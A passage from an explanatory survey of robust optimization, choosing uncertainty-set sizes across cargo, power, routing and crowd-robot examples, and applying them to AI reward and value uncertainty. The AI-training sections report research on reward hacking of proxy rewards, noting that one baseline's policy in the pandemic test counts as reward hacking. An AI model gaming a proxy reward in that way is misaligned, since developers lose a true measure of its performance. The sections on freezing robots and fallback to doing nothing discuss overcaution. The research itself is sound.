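where Z also has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and is uncorrelated with P. The worst case comes from choosing Z.

Let L be the ratio between how often the new policy takes an action in a given situation and how often the reference policy does. The new policy's average of Z equals the reference policy's average of (L − 1)Z. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which also gave equal weights in the portfolio case, the lowest possible value is minus the size of the part of L − 1 that is uncorrelated with P. The guaranteed reward is therefore

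r × E(P) − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − E(P)²),

where E(P) is the new policy's average proxy score and χ² is the reference policy's average of (L − 1)², a measure of how far the two policies differ.

Suppose the reference policy chooses equally often among four actions, whose proxy scores are 1, 1, −1 and −1, and r is 0.5. A policy that splits its choices evenly between the two actions that score 1 has E(P) = 1 and χ² = 1, so it guarantees 0.5. A policy that always takes the first action has the same expected proxy score, but its χ² is 3, so its guarantee is 0.5 − 0.87 × 1.41 = −0.72. The robust method prefers the even split because the true reward could be low for one of the two actions, but it can't be low for both and still have a correlation of 0.5 with the proxy.

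Copying the reference policy makes both terms zero, so it guarantees a reward of exactly 0, the same as the reference policy's. A policy with a positive guarantee will beat the reference policy if the true reward is in the set. The guarantee doesn't cover actions that the reference policy never takes, because a correlation measured on its behaviour gives no information about them. The worst case for those actions can be arbitrarily bad.

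### What the protection cost

Liu and colleagues compared their max-min method with ORPO, a method from Laidlaw and colleagues that trains on the proxy reward and penalizes every departure from the reference policy. The max-min formula does not penalize the part of the departure that follows the proxy.

Each of the five tests uses a proxy reward with a known flaw. In the traffic test, the proxy rewards speed, while the true reward is based on commuting time. In the pandemic test, the proxy ignores the political cost of restrictions. In the glucose test, it uses the patient's expected costs instead of a health measure. In the gardening test, it gives a simulated gardener a bonus for standing at a sprinkler, although the true reward counts only watered tomatoes. In the last test, the proxy is a reward model with 70 million parameters, used to train a language model, and a reward model with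 8 billion parameters supplies the true reward.

| Test | Reference policy | ORPO | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 |

The figures are true rewards, so higher is better. In the traffic, tomato and language-model tests, the max-min policy's gain over the reference policy was between two-thirds and three-quarters of ORPO's. In the pandemic test, ORPO did worse than the reference policy, which counts as reward hacking, and the max-min policy did better. The two were close in the glucose test. The comparison favors ORPO because its designers choose its settings by looking at the true reward, which a developer can't see. Liu and colleagues chose r by the worst-case reward.

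Only the language-model test included an ensemble. It reached 16.12, and its gain was less than half that of the max-min policy. Yet it had the highest proxy score, a sign that some of its apparent progress was not real.

The max-min policies scored much higher than ORPO's on the worst-case reward. In units of the reward's standard deviation under the reference policy, they scored −268 in the traffic test, against about −19,600 for ORPO, and −63 in the pandemic test, against −5.3 million. But copying the reference policy would have scored 0. By the method's own standard, then, the reference policy was the most robust choice in every test, and training had not found the best policy for the problem it was solving. Most of the trained policies still beat the reference policy on the true reward, because their true reward was much higher than their reward under the worst member of the set.

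### The wrong amount of protection

The result depends heavily on r. Liu and colleagues trained policies with nine values from 0.1 to 0.9 in four of the tests.

| Test | True reward, reference policy | True reward, r = 0.1 | True reward, r = 0.9 | Values of r that beat the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −1,428 | −1,337 | 0.3 and 0.4 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −18.5 | −11.1 | 0.7 to 0.9 |
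| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −169.3 | −48.2 | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.2 to 0.6 |

With the largest set, at r = 0.1, all four policies did worse than the reference policy, the outcome the protection was meant to prevent. Liu and colleagues blame overly conservative training, which guards against extreme forms of hacking and so hurts general performance. But a policy that was only too cautious would have copied the reference policy and matched its reward, so the poor results also point to a failure of the training itself. At r = 0.1 the penalty has about ten times the weight of the proxy, so the policy learns mostly from the penalty. A separate network has to estimate that penalty, and Liu and colleagues found such estimates unreliable for rarely visited situations.

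No single value of r worked in all four tests. For developers who know nothing about the correlation, Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate value, since values of 0.3 to 0.4 held up best in the traffic and tomato tests. But in the pandemic and glucose tests, those values gave policies worse than the reference policy.

Their rule of choosing the r with the best worst-case reward did better and found a useful value every time, though not always the best one. In the glucose test it led to r = 0.9 and a true reward of −48.2, when r = 0.8 would have given −33.3.

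A developer who can get some true scores can estimate r directly. If 100 independent samples of the reference policy's behaviour show a correlation of 0.5 between the proxy and the true reward, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 0.34 to 0.63. Using the lower end would cut the guarantee in the four-action example from 0.5 to 0.34. Liu and colleagues also propose, as future work, choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case regret over all values of r. Kurtz and van Parys make a similar proposal for uncertainty sets of unknown size.

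### Smaller sets from known features

Most reward functions in the correlation set are implausible descriptions of what anyone wants. Liu and colleagues therefore tested a smaller set, in which the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and the distance between cars, and only the weights are unknown. Apart from the correlation condition, this is the same problem the budget planner has with disputed weights.

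Protecting against the smaller set sacrificed less true reward. The true reward rose from −750 to −675 in the traffic test, nearly the same as ORPO's, and from −11.0 to −9.9 in the pandemic test, the best of any method. The guarantees against this set were also positive, at 0.20 and 0.65, so the policies were certain to beat the reference policy if the list of features was complete.

The feature set wasn't complete. When Liu and colleagues recomputed the worst case with the features of the true reward, which include commuting time and political cost, the guarantees fell to −0.12 and −0.17. The guarantees for policies trained against the larger set barely changed, but they were already negative. As with the cargo planner's independent errors, the protection that sacrificed less performance held only if an assumption was true.

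### What a cautious system falls back on

In *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) place reward sets in a broader framework. They estimate the objective, then train against the worst objective within distance d₀ of the estimate. To set d₀, the developer has to know roughly how far the objective in use may be from the one in training.

A safety limit can also be expressed as a set of reward functions. Suppose a system must keep some harm below a limit, and the objective subtracts the excess over the limit times an unknown weight between 0 and 100. If the policy exceeds the limit by 0.1, the worst case uses a weight of 100 and subtracts 10 points. If the policy stays within the limit, the worst case uses a weight of 0 and subtracts nothing. Training against the worst case enforces the limit if the largest weight is high enough for the penalty to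 exceed whatever the system could gain by breaking the limit.

The shape of the set also determines how a system behaves when the set is very large. If the objective is the usual total reward and the ball uses ordinary distance, the worst case subtracts d₀ times the length of the vector that lists how often the policy takes each action in each situation. That length is smallest when the policy takes every action in every situation equally often. A growing ball therefore pushes the system towards random behaviour, for the same reason that doubt about returns pushes an investor towards equal weights. Equal weights may be sensible for a portfolio, but it would be dangerous for a self-driving car to choose its actions at random.

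With either a correlation set or an ensemble, a cautious system falls back on an existing policy, so it is only as safe as that policy. With the correlation set, the guarantee for any policy that departs from the reference policy falls to zero or below as r approaches 0, so the best the system can do is copy the reference policy. With an ensemble, Yan and colleagues show that a constant score gives training no direction, so the penalty for moving away from the starting model eventually pulls the policy back to it.

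## What the ten cases share and where they part

The table puts the ten cases side by side, counting the simulated assets and the queue as separate cases.

| Case | Uncertain data | Source of the set's size | Measure of cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo | Item weights | Bound on the chance of overloading | Cargo value at the estimated weights | 1.54 percent lost, against 5.5 percent with the box |
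| Ten simulated assets | Returns | Statistical test with two tolerances of 10 percent | 10th percentile of the true return | −0.4 percent, against −1.1 percent with the box |
| Queue | Service times and gaps between arrivals | Statistical test with a chosen violation probability | Upper bound on the median wait | 14.4, against 55.1 from a classical formula |
| Stock portfolios | Expected returns | Return target and risk limit | Sharpe ratio on later data, against no protection | Lower in five of six markets |
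| Dispatch | Wind and solar output | Number of sampled forecasts | Cost of the first interval | Small increase, not given in percent |
| Warehouse | Demand | Assumed error of up to 20 percent | Worst-case cost, against the nominal cost | 33 percent more |
| Power plants | Electricity demand | Simulated costs at several budgets | Average simulated cost, including shortages | Up to 5.48 percent less than with a reserve rule |
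| Trains | Running times | Cap on lost profit | Profit given up | 5 percent by choice, for 17 percent less delay |
| Public money | Weights on four goals | Assumptions about which weights are defensible | Change in each city's share | 3 to 19 points more for New York |
| AI training | What people want | Correlation with the proxy, chosen by worst-case reward | Gain in true reward over the reference policy | Two-thirds to three-quarters of a rival method's gain in three of five tests |

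These results can't be used to rank the cases, because the measures differ. The cargo figure is a loss at the estimated weights, while the power plant figure includes the cost of shortages, so savings from avoiding shortages can offset the cost of protection. The baseline matters too. Robust schedules were cheaper than those from a reserve rule in one study and more expensive than stochastic schedules in another.

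In the cargo, asset and dispatch cases, sets smaller than the box saved a lot, but they were only as reliable as the planner's knowledge of how errors move together.

The cases differ most in what the planner can do once the data arrive. A warehouse manager can reorder and a dispatcher can delay a train, but a cargo planner cannot change the load once it is in the hold. The cases also differ in whether anyone ever learns the true values. Someone can weigh the cargo afterward, but no later measurement shows how much each public goal should count.

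### Does shape matter as much as size?

Chassein and Goerigk (2016), in *Variable-Sized Uncertainty and Inverse Problems in Robust Optimization*, write the worst-case cost of a plan as

estimated cost + λ × penalty,

where λ is the size of the set and its shape determines the penalty. Suppose a driver can take side streets (10 roads, 20 minutes), a main road (6 roads, 20.3 minutes) or a motorway (3 roads, 21 minutes). The table shows which route has the best worst case as the set grows.

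| Possible delays | Side streets best | Main road best | Motorway best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each road up to s percent slower | at every size | never | never |
| Each road up to s seconds slower | s below 4.5 | s from 4.5 to 14 | s above 14 |
| Ellipsoid with a radius of s seconds | s below 25 | s from 25 to 59 | s above 59 |
| Up to s seconds of delay in total | at every size | never | never |

If every road can be slower by the same percentage, the worst case multiplies all three travel times by the same factor. If only the total delay has a limit, the whole delay can fall on whichever route the driver takes, so every route gets the same penalty. In both cases, enlarging the uncertainty set never changes the driver's choice.

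*Robust optimization of a broad class of heterogeneous vehicle routing problems* (Subramanyam, Repoussis and Gounaris, 2018) compares five classes of uncertainty set on the same 74 delivery problems, with up to 160 customers each. The planner chooses trucks and routes so that no demand in the set overloads a truck. Each customer's demand could differ from its estimate by up to 10 percent, and the researchers made the trucks 10 percent larger so that a robust plan would exist.

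With the box, the plans cost about 6 percent more than plans made as if the estimates were exact. Controlling the size and shape of the set reduced the extra cost to about 2 percent. The box raises demand by 10 percent, and the trucks' capacity was also raised by 10 percent, so the box's plan is also the best plan for the original trucks with known demand. The 6 percent is therefore the cost of doing without the larger trucks.

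To see how the five classes treat a single truck, suppose it visits 10 of 100 customers, all in the same one of four equal regions, and each customer is expected to order 10 units, give or take 1. Subramanyam and colleagues used the settings below to time their algorithms.

| Set | Reserve on the truck |
|---|---|
| Box | 10 units |
| At most 20 of the 100 customers at their highest demand | 10 units |
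| Each region's total at most 5 percent above its estimate | 10 units |
| Four regional factors, with 70 percent of the weight on the customer's own region | 8 units |
| All mixtures of the estimate and 20 random demand patterns | about 3.4 units |
| Ellipsoid that just fits inside the box | 3.2 units |

The second and third sets exclude most of the box, but neither reduces this truck's reserve. Up to twenty customers may have high demand, and the truck serves only ten. The region's total demand may rise by 12.5 units, and these ten customers can add only 10. As with Poss's road network, a budget set for the whole problem is too large for a plan that uses a small part of it.

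The smallest reserves also protect least. If the errors are independent and uniformly distributed, demand exceeds the ellipsoid's reserve on about 4 percent of trips. If all ten customers order 1 unit extra at once, the truck is 6.8 units short. Subramanyam and colleagues compared the plans' costs with the nominal cost but didn't test the plans on new demand, so the 2 percent doesn't show how often the cheaper plans would fail. In some classes they changed size and shape together, so their results don't show how much each contributed.

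Chassein, Dokka and Goerigk (2018), in *Algorithms and Uncertainty Sets for Data-Driven Robust Shortest Path Problems*, did test their routes on new data. They used 46 days of Chicago traffic speeds, recorded every 15 minutes, on a network of 538 junctions and 1,308 road sections. They built the uncertainty sets from three-quarters of the 271 morning rush-hour records and kept the rest for testing. For 200 random trips, they computed the best route under six shapes of set, each in 20 sizes, and measured the average travel time, the worst time, and the average of the worst 5 percent.

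The convex hull, the smallest convex region containing all the records, gave the best trade-off between average and worst times on the records used to build it. It lost this advantage on the held-out records because the routes were fitted too closely to the sample. Permutohulls, which protect against averages of the worst records, and ellipsoids remained among the best shapes on new data. Larger boxes and larger budgeted sets tended to lengthen both average and worst times. Chassein and colleagues conclude that budgeted sets are inadequate for this problem, and that a scaled-down box performs better and makes the problem easier to solve.

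Ignoring correlations between roads changed the ellipsoid's results by less than 0.005 percent. For the wind farms, by contrast, a small correlation more than tripled the spread of the total error. Correlations probably mattered less for the roads because a citywide slowdown affects all routes and so rarely changes which one is best.

How a planner builds a budgeted set also matters. *Constructing Data-Driven Budgeted Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) compares three constructions on Chicago travel times, using 50 to 1,000 scenarios for each of ten trips. Two had a budget of 1, but one gave a much higher guaranteed upper limit on travel times than the other. The paper compares guarantees, so it doesn't show whether a better construction would reverse the 2018 finding on actual trips.

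### Who chose the size, and by what test?

Each method in the table for choosing the size of the uncertainty set requires something different from the planner. Starting from an accepted failure rate suits constraints that must rarely fail, but the theorems behind this method assume independent data. To compare simulated costs, the planner must put a price on each shortage. A planner who sets a cap on losses or a target needs neither a failure rate nor a price. For the warehouse and the public budget, the modeller assumed a range.

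Choosing the size of an uncertainty set by average results on held-out data can weaken protection. Gotoh and colleagues point out that a robust decision is not guaranteed to have a lower average cost on new data than the nominal one, and that any gain is usually small. They add that a planner who also considers optimistic decisions, which plan for favourable data, can always lower the average cost further. Such decisions are more sensitive to errors in the model, so a test based on average cost favours less robust decisions. Chassein and colleagues added their two measures of bad outcomes for a similar reason, because the route with the lowest average time would win by definition if only the average counted.

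Planners can also leave the size of the uncertainty set open. Chassein and Goerigk compute a shortest list of plans that contains a best plan for every size, and the decision maker picks from the list. The method starts with the plan that has the lowest estimated cost and the plan with the lowest penalty, and finds the size at which they tie. It then looks for a better plan at that size and, if it finds one, repeats the search among smaller and larger sizes.

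For the driver who expects each road to be up to s seconds slower, the side streets and the motorway tie when s is about 8.6. The main road is better at that value, so it joins the list. Further searching finds no other routes, so the list has three. The driver now needs to know only whether roads are likely to vary by less than 4.5 seconds, more than 14, or something in between.

Chassein and Goerigk also ask how large a set can become before the nominal plan stops being the best robust plan. For this driver, the limit is 4.5 seconds per road. If the likely errors are smaller than that, the size of the set doesn't affect which plan is best. If all the intervals widen at the same rate, the list can't be longer than the number of uncertain costs, but if they widen at different rates, it can grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the network.

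If every available size of uncertainty set raises average cost too much, Gotoh and colleagues suggest changing the system. In their inventory example, return contracts improve the trade-off between average cost and sensitivity.

### When protection stopped useful action

Too much protection left the warehouse manager without a workable fixed plan, made the timetable too slow to publish, and moved the portfolio into a single stock. It also cost power systems more than the shortages it prevented would have, and it produced AI policies worse than the reference policy.

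*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the "freezing robot" problem, which affects robots moving through crowds. Once a scene is complex enough, the planning software classifies every forward path as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary detours, although a safe path usually exists.

Suppose a corridor is 3 metres wide, and the robot and a person each have a radius of 30 cm. If the forecast of the person's position in a few seconds may be off by up to 1 metre in any direction, the robot's centre must stay at least 1.6 metres from the forecast position, so one person walking down the middle blocks the whole corridor. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) describes this "uncertainty explosion" as one cause of freezing.

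Trautman and Krause argue that a smaller set would do little to solve the problem, because uncertainty about each person's path has little to do with it. In one of their experiments, a robot using a method that reduced this uncertainty was still highly overcautious. Even perfect forecasts of individual paths wouldn't help. Suppose three people walk abreast, 40 cm apart, towards a robot that is 60 cm wide. If they keep to their paths, the robot can't get through. In reality, one of them steps aside by 30 cm, which makes the gap wide enough.

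Trautman and Krause therefore forecast all the paths together, including the robot's. Their model makes the probability of a combination of paths proportional to

ψ × p(robot's path) × p(first person's path) × p(second person's path) × …,

where ψ is a factor that falls whenever any two paths come close at the same moment. Combinations in which people and robot make room for each other thus become more likely than those in which they collide. The robot finds the most likely combination, takes the first step of its own path, and repeats the calculation. This gives up the worst-case guarantee, because the robot no longer protects itself against people who refuse to make room.

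Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, extended the model to people with several possible destinations and tested it in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. The robot had to cross 6 metres of the crowded room, and the team completed 488 runs over about three months. If the robot came within 1 metre of a person and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision, the operator stopped the robot and the run counted as unsafe.

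| Planning method | Runs | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Separate forecast for each person | 126 | 63 percent |
| Cooperation, one destination per person | 89 | 28 percent |
| Cooperation, several possible destinations | 108 | 19 percent |

The robot with separate forecasts was dangerous because it was so cautious. It found no safe path through the crowd, so it crept along the walls, where it couldn't steer precisely enough to avoid collisions. A simpler planner that only moved straight ahead was always safe, but it stopped at densities above 0.55 people per square metre. At most densities, the cooperative robot with several destinations was nearly as fast as one under human remote control. Above 0.8 people per square metre, where people stand almost shoulder to shoulder, the autonomous planners consistently failed.

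Trautman and colleagues acknowledge that an operator within a few metres of the robot probably influenced the crowd. Cooperation also required people to notice the robot. Patrons hardly saw the first version in denser crowds, so the team enlarged it to the size of a human torso and added a head and a sun hat.

The robot, the warehouse manager and the train dispatcher all regained their freedom because the planner in each case modelled how someone would respond later instead of assuming a smaller range of errors.

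Freezing remains a problem in dense crowds. According to *Frozone* (2020), avoiding it completely is difficult beyond a certain density unless people cooperate, so the method aimed only to reduce freezing at up to 1 person per square metre. According to *HiCrowd* (2026), existing methods still tend to get stuck when a dense crowd walks towards the robot. The *HiCrowd* robot follows people heading in its direction, which significantly reduced freezing in tests on recorded and synthetic crowds.

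Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*, tried to restore a guarantee by letting the set depend on the robot's plan. The software makes a plan, simulates how people would react to it, measures the forecast errors in those simulations, and plans again with safety margins that cover a chosen share of errors. The guarantee holds only if real people react like the simulated ones, and the published tests were all in simulation.

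Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026) note in *CoCoNav* that large calibrated sets can leave a planner with no permitted path if it treats them as hard constraints. Their planner instead treats the margins as penalties, so it can still propose a path when they are large. A separate check accepts the path only if it keeps the full margin from every forecast position. Otherwise the robot looks for a slower or turning manoeuvre that passes the check, and brakes if there is none.

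The method limits the long-run share of moments when the robot is too close to someone. The limit is the chosen error rate, plus a term that shrinks over time, plus the share of moments when the robot missed a person or had no action that passed the check. A crowd that leaves the robot without an approved action therefore weakens the guarantee. The margin also grows with the crowd, because the method combines everyone's forecast errors into one number and applies it to each person. If nine people's forecasts are each off by 20 cm, the combined error is 60 cm, so the robot has to keep an extra 60 cm from each of them.

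It is hard to judge how well any of these methods copes with denser crowds because, as *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) points out, many demonstrations neither report controlled crowd densities nor test densities beyond those seen in development. Robots can also be overcautious with few people around. *CoopUQ* (2026) reports 48 trials with real robots in four everyday settings, each with one to three pedestrians. It attributes the runs that timed out mainly to conservative behaviour, in which the robot slowed down or moved back and forth among furniture and nearby pedestrians.

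## Which sizing methods still work for a set of values

When designers are unsure what an AI system should value, the uncertainty set contains value functions, which are rules that score outcomes. This admissible value set includes every value function that nobody has ruled out as the right one to serve. The designers still have to choose its size, but they lack much of the information that cargo planners and grid operators use.

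### How the size changes the choice

Suppose a system can carry out a bold plan, carry out a careful plan, or do nothing, which is its default. By the best estimate of people's values, the bold plan is worth 10, the careful plan 6 and doing nothing 0. Let λ be the size of the admissible value set. Under the worst value function in the set, the bold plan is worth 10 − 15λ and the careful plan 6 − 4λ, while doing nothing is still worth 0.

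| λ | Bold plan, worst case | Careful plan, worst case | Robust choice | Price of robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | Bold plan | 0 |
| 0.2 | 7 | 5.2 | Bold plan | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 4 | Careful plan | 40 percent |
| 1 | −5 | 2 | Careful plan | 40 percent |
| 2 | −20 | −2 | Nothing | 100 percent |

The bold plan has the better guarantee until λ reaches 4/11, or about 0.36. The careful plan is then the robust choice until λ reaches 1.5, where its guarantee falls to zero. The price of robustness is 0 below 4/11, 40 percent between 4/11 and 1.5, and 100 percent above 1.5. Within the middle range, λ can more than quadruple without changing the choice, so the designers need only a rough idea of its size. If the system had no careful plan, it would stop acting at λ = 2/3 and give up all 10 points at once.

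### Budgets, tests and samples

A budget of uncertainty can be much smaller than the number of uncertain quantities only if many independent errors partly cancel. Errors about values often have a common source, such as the same annotators or instructions. If 100 uncertain scores come from four groups of annotators, each with its own bias, the designers have to allow for all 100 errors at once, as the crate planner did with four scales.

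The best reply is that some shared errors don't matter. If the annotators score every option one point too high, the ranking stays the same, just as a citywide slowdown rarely changes which route is fastest. So the budget only has to cover errors in the differences between options. This doesn't help with a bias that favours one option over another, such as a liking for long answers.

Statistical tests and conformal calibration compare past predictions with what actually happened. Designers can observe demand but not the true value of an outcome, so for values they can only compare predictions with more human judgements. The guarantee then covers the next judgement rather than the true value. Suppose the set contains an annotator's verdict at least 90 percent of the time, and the verdict is right 90 percent of the time. The set then contains the right verdict at least 80 percent of the time.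 But designers can't measure how often the verdicts are right by collecting more of them from the same annotators.

Zhao and colleagues calibrate regret directly because a radius or a budget may be hard to interpret in terms of decision quality. Regret is also hard to calibrate for a set of values, because calculating it requires the true value of both the chosen plan and the best alternative. Designers can instead ask experts to study a small sample of cases closely and treat their verdicts as the truth. Comparing quick judgements with these verdicts shows how often the two differ, but not whether the verdicts are right.

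The scenario approach needs a distribution to sample from, and designers can sample people even though they can't sample the right values. Suppose each person would accept a certain change up to some limit, and the designers go only as far as the lowest limit among 300 randomly chosen people. The crate planner's formula applies because a single person's answer determines the decision. It gives 95 percent confidence that at most 1 percent of the population would think the change goes too far.

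This guarantee is useful for a public decision, but it covers only how many people would object, not whether they are right. Alternatively, the designers can assign probabilities to the value functions and sample from that distribution, but the guarantee is then only as good as the probabilities.

### Waiting and asking

The warehouse manager learned the demand every month regardless of the order, but evidence about values comes only if someone asks for it or if people can react to what the system does. A decision rule also has to state in advance what the system will do after each possible observation. Ben-Haim (2012) argues in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* that people's future behaviour is partly unpredictable because it depends on discoveries nobody has made yet. If people's values also change as they learn, no rule written today can cover all the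 changes.

A planner who looks only at the worst case may see no reason to wait for evidence, even when it does come. Suppose λ is 1 and the same value function is the worst one for both plans. If that value function is right, the system will choose the careful plan and get 2, the same as its guarantee without waiting. But if the best estimate is right, the system can choose the bold plan and get 10 instead of 6. If waiting takes 1 point off the result, it lowers the guarantee from 2 to 1 and raises the result under the best estimate from 6 to 9.

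Waiting to choose does raise the guarantee if the plans fail under different value functions. In the public budget example with three indivisible plans, A and B do badly under opposite weights. Once the weights are uncertain enough, a planner who has to choose immediately funds C and guarantees only 4, while one who learns the weights first can guarantee 5.

Designers can also shrink the set by asking people to compare options, but the basic method of Zhang and colleagues assumes that the answers contain no errors. A person who answers wrongly 5 percent of the time has a 40 percent chance of making at least one error in ten questions, and one error is enough to discard the right value function. The error budget in the Los Angeles housing method protects against occasional errors, but it helps less if the person misunderstands all the questions in the same way, has a reason to mislead, or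 gives answers that the AI system itself has influenced. In those cases, designers end up trusting a small set that doesn't contain the right values.

### Caps and targets

Caps and targets avoid most of these requirements, because the designers need only a nominal value function and a tolerance. Suppose they will give up at most half the nominal value, which rules out doing nothing. Of the two remaining plans, the careful one keeps a positive guarantee up to λ = 1.5 and the bold one only up to λ = 2/3, so they choose the careful plan. If they cap the loss at 30 percent, only the bold plan is left.

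Under a cap below 100 percent, the system therefore never falls back on doing nothing. This avoids what Ben-Haim calls "epistemic paralysis", for which he cites John Locke's image of a man who sits still and perishes because he has no wings to fly. But the system then also acts when it shouldn't. If the right value function is the worst one at λ = 2, the careful plan is worth −2, and doing nothing would have been better.

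With a target, the designers name the lowest acceptable value and ask how large λ can become before each plan might miss it.

| Lowest acceptable value | Largest λ, bold plan | Largest λ, careful plan | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 1.5 | Careful plan |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.75 | Careful plan |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.25 | Bold plan |
| 7 | 0.20 | None | Bold plan |

The choice switches to the bold plan once the target is more demanding than about 4.5, because the careful plan then leaves little room above the target.

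Designers who don't want to set a target or a single λ can use the rule by Kurtz and van Parys, which limits the gap between a plan's guarantee and the best available guarantee across all sizes. The careful plan's largest gap is 4 points if λ can't exceed 2.5. Under this rule, the careful plan is the best choice when the largest λ the designers consider is between about 0.73 and 4. Under the ordinary worst-case rule, it stops being the best choice at 1.5.

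Kurtz and van Parys warn against replacing this gap with ordinary regret. In their example, a planner chooses where to put a hub without knowing the distribution of customers. The location with the lowest worst-case regret had a higher worst-case cost than the location based on the forecast alone, no matter how wrong the forecast was allowed to be. Regret also counts missed gains in favourable cases, so minimizing it can lead to a decision that protects less against unfavourable ones.

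### The dispute over info-gap theory

Info-gap decision theory is based on the question in the target table, how large λ can become before a plan might miss the target. Ben-Haim (2010), who founded the theory, recommends it when nobody knows how wrong the best estimate may be. He distinguishes it from choosing the plan with the best worst case. Suppose the designers think that λ is 0.5 and need a value of at least 5. The careful plan has the best worst case, but that is only 4. Under info-gap theory, the bold plan is better because it delivers at least 5 for a wider range of value functions.

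Sniedovich (2012), in *Fooled by Local Robustness*, objects that this approach examines only the neighbourhood of the estimate. This makes it unsuitable when the estimate is poor and the range of possible values is vast, which is the situation the theory is meant for.

Suppose the right weight on privacy could be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the estimate is 10. A narrow plan meets its target if the weight is between 5 and 15, and a broad plan meets it if the weight is between 6 and 100. The narrow plan tolerates an error of 5 and the broad plan an error of 4, so the narrow plan ranks higher under info-gap theory, even though it works over 10 percent of the range and the broad plan works over 94 percent. If the weight could be as high as 1,000, the two tolerances would still be 5 and 4. In *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory*, Sniedovich calls this kind of invariance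 absurd. Changing the estimate from 10 to 12, however, would reverse the choice, because the narrow plan would then tolerate an error of 3 and the broad plan an error of 6.

Ben-Haim replies that an info-gap model is a family of sets that usually grows without limit, so it isn't confined to the area around the estimate. He agrees that a different estimate usually leads to a different decision, but says the theory measures how wrong the estimate can be before the outcome becomes unacceptable, rather than assuming the estimate is right. He also cites theorems showing that, under particular conditions, the option that tolerates the largest error is also the most likely to succeed.

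The growing family of sets doesn't resolve the objection, because the calculation leaves out every value beyond the first one where a plan fails. The theorems don't help in the privacy example either. If every weight from 0 to 100 is equally likely, the plan that tolerates the larger error is far less likely to succeed. Ben-Haim's case is stronger when the estimate is reasonably good but nobody can say how good.

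The two also disagree about whether the theory is new. Sniedovich proves that info-gap theory is a special case of Wald's maximin model, the 1940s rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. Ben-Haim accepts that maximin can describe any info-gap decision, but only by assuming a suitable amount of uncertainty after the fact. Kurtz and van Parys find a similar connection for robust satisficing. If the satisficing problem is convex, at least one of its best solutions also solves an ordinary robust problem for some set size. In their hub example, a target 4 percent above the nominal cost gave the same location as a set with a radius of 0.1.

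Hayes, Barry and colleagues (2013) independently reviewed the theory's use in ecology in *Severe uncertainty and info-gap decision theory*, and they share Sniedovich's concerns about the estimate and the local analysis. They add that ecologists who use the theory typically ignore errors in the structure of their models and dependence between parameters. They advise against using the theory as a default method.

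For a set of values, this means that widening the set around a bad estimate protects against the error only once the set includes the right values. If the worst value function at λ = 2 is the right one, every set smaller than 1.5 leads to a harmful plan and every larger one leads to doing nothing, so no size gives a plan that is both useful and safe.

Several estimates from different sources help more than a larger set around one estimate. If three groups put the weight on privacy at 10, 40 and 80, the narrow plan misses its target at two of those weights, while the broad plan meets it at all three.

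### Values have no common scale

Switching from kilograms to grams multiplies every weight by the same factor, so it doesn't affect which cargo plan is best. Value functions have no standard unit, so the designers can multiply one of them by ten without changing how it ranks options or gambles. But doing so can change which option they choose, because finding the worst case requires comparing scores from different value functions.

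Suppose a system can release medical records without names, publish only a summary, or keep the records locked away, which scores 0. There are two admissible value functions, one that stresses health research and one that stresses privacy.

| Option | Health scores | Privacy scores | Worst case | Worst case if privacy scores are ten times as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release the records | 10 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
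| Publish a summary | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

The robust choice changes from the summary to the release when the scores are multiplied, although both sets of scores represent the same values.

A common remedy is to rescale each value function so that the default action scores 0 and the best option scores 1, but then adding an option that the system would never choose can reverse its choice between the others. The release scores 1 for health and 0.4 for privacy after rescaling, and the summary scores 0.6 and 1, so the summary has the better worst case. Suppose the system could also release the records with the patients' names, which scores 20 for health and −5 for privacy before rescaling. With this option included, the worst case after rescaling is 0.4 for the release without names and 0.3 for the summary, so the system chooses the release without names.

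Zhang and colleagues set every utility function to 0 at the lowest amount of money and 1 at the highest. This works well when all outcomes are amounts of money within a known range, but outcomes in general have no obvious range. The correlation set for AI training rescales rewards by how much they vary under the reference policy, so a different reference policy could lead to a different choice.

Some conclusions still hold on any scale. Rescaling a value function doesn't change whether it rates a plan above doing nothing. In the λ example, the careful plan loses its positive guarantee at 1.5 and the bold plan at 2/3, however the designers rescale the value functions. The switch between the two plans at 4/11 does depend on the scale. Designers can therefore use a set of values to show that a plan is acceptable without choosing a common scale, but they need one to rank two acceptable plans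 by their worst cases.

### When no evidence could shrink the set

Zhang and colleagues assume that a person has a true utility function that the modeller doesn't know. With values, there may be nothing further to discover. Someone may have no settled view of how much privacy a medical advance is worth, and two groups may disagree even after hearing all the evidence.

Suppose λ is now 1, and 0.5 of that comes from disagreement that no evidence could resolve. Research can then reduce λ only to 0.5, where the careful plan is still the robust choice. If the unresolvable part is only 0.2, further research could make the bold plan the robust choice and recover 4 points of nominal value. The designers therefore need to know how much of the disagreement would survive more evidence before they decide whether to fund the research.

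If part of the set is permanent, methods that size it by statistical error don't apply to that part, because more data won't narrow it. Deciding whose views belong in the set is then a political or moral question. But the case for the worst-case rule becomes stronger in one respect. If the set reflects a lasting disagreement, the worst value function belongs to actual people whom the plan would harm by their own standards, whereas if it reflects ignorance, that value function may be wrong and protecting against it may be a waste.

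### The optimizer's curse

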